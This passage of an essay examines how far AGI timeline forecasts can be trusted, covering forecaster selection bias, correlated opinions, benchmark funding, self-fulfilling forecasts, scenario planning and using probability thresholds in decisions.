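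Company leaders' incentive to exaggerate doesn't make their forecasts wrong, and in Todd's review they were only slightly too optimistic. The AI Futures Project also argues, reasonably, that company researchers' forecasts deserve some weight. If nobody at the companies thought AI could take over coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so some of them expecting it must count at least slightly in its favour.

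Companies can also influence the tests on which forecasters build their records. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, according to Sarma and colleagues. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. This gave outsiders less reason to trust the score, though it doesn't show that the score was inflated.

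Independent groups have their own biases, partly because of who joins them. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 well-informed people expect AGI soon. If 30% of those 100 take up AI forecasting and only 2% of the rest do, the field will have 30 people who expect AGI soon and 18 who don't. More than 60% of forecasters will then hold a view that only 10% of informed people share. (Some people will have come to expect AGI soon because they studied the evidence closely, so the field's majority could still be right.)

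Forecasters also influence one another. Lifland says he moved his median from 2038 to 2035 in 2024 at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. Kokotajlo moved the other way in August 2025, when he said he broadly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt after a conversation about timelines. Listening to well-informed people is sensible, but an outsider who hears the same date from all three learns less than if they had reached it independently. If ten forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, their forecasts together provide less information than two independent ones. It would help if forecasters published their estimates from both before and after they considered other people's opinions.

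Sarma and colleagues also found few independent forecasting models. One person or team usually builds each influential model, and nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the results or look for coding errors. Such checks can matter a lot, since corrections helped move Lifland's median by two years in 2025.

### Forecasts that change the future

Unlike a weather forecast, an AGI forecast can affect when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues compare this effect to Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. Chip companies began using the trend as a schedule, and Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since any company that fell behind would lose to its competitors. A widely believed date for AGI could likewise attract the money and researchers needed to meet it.

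A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Lifland and colleagues called for a pause in the same post that said a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. If governments or companies agree to a pause, the AI may arrive late because people believed the forecast. The forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, so nobody will be able to score it if one happens, and its only outcome will provide almost no evidence about the forecasters' judgement.

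### Should anyone give a number?

Some people conclude that forecasters shouldn't publish odds at all. A number looks more reliable than the reasoning behind it, and readers tend to remember one year and forget the uncertainty. If that year passes without AGI, they may dismiss warnings that were sound. Some policies make sense whether AGI is three years away or twenty, so their supporters may see little point in arguing about the date.

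Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts mainly to build scenarios. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because such a war is plausible and would matter enormously. A government also can't tell from a 20% forecast of AGI whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance. Sarma and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on events that would change the plan, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research.

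Scenarios also have the advantage that critics can object to specific steps. Kokotajlo and colleagues invited people to challenge *AI 2027* and planned to offer thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. But the details that make a scenario easy to discuss also make it less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole scenario has an 11% chance. Readers may still find it more believable than a vague forecast.

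Another option is to publish a very broad distribution. The argument for this is that well-informed people have seen the same evidence and disagreed for years, so anyone confident of a narrow range must think most of the others are mistaken, without a track record to support that judgment. Many forecasters' distributions are already broad. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo gave TED-AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later. By his odds, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

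A broad distribution is good protection against overconfidence, but it doesn't determine how much of the probability belongs in the next five years. Suppose three forecasters put the five-year chance at 60%, 25% and 8%. Weighting them equally gives 31%. Tripling the first forecaster's weight gives 43%, while tripling the last forecaster's weight instead gives 22%. All three mixtures are broad. Choosing between them requires a judgement about whom to trust, and the track record that should inform that judgement is missing. Averaging can also dilute good evidence if only one forecaster has it, and some of the breadth may come only from different definitions of AGI.

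The main argument for giving a number is that decisions imply odds anyway. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on preparations that will save $10 billion if AGI arrives within five years and nothing otherwise. If it cares only about the expected saving, the spending is worthwhile when the chance of AGI is above 10%. An official who says nobody can know the odds and rejects the plan is acting as if they were below 10%. If the official stated that estimate openly, other people could challenge it.

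This reply justifies only rougher odds than forecasters often give. The government needs to know only whether the chance is above or below 10%, so Lifland and Kokotajlo could disagree by decades about AGI's expected arrival and still give it the same advice. But other choices have thresholds in the range where forecasters disagree. A researcher might be choosing between a six-month project and a five-year one that would be worthless if AGI came first. If the short project is worth 70% as much as the long one completed in time, the long one is the better choice only when the chance of AGI within five years is below 30%. The researcher would then do better to choose the long project if the chance is 20%, but the short one if it is 50%.
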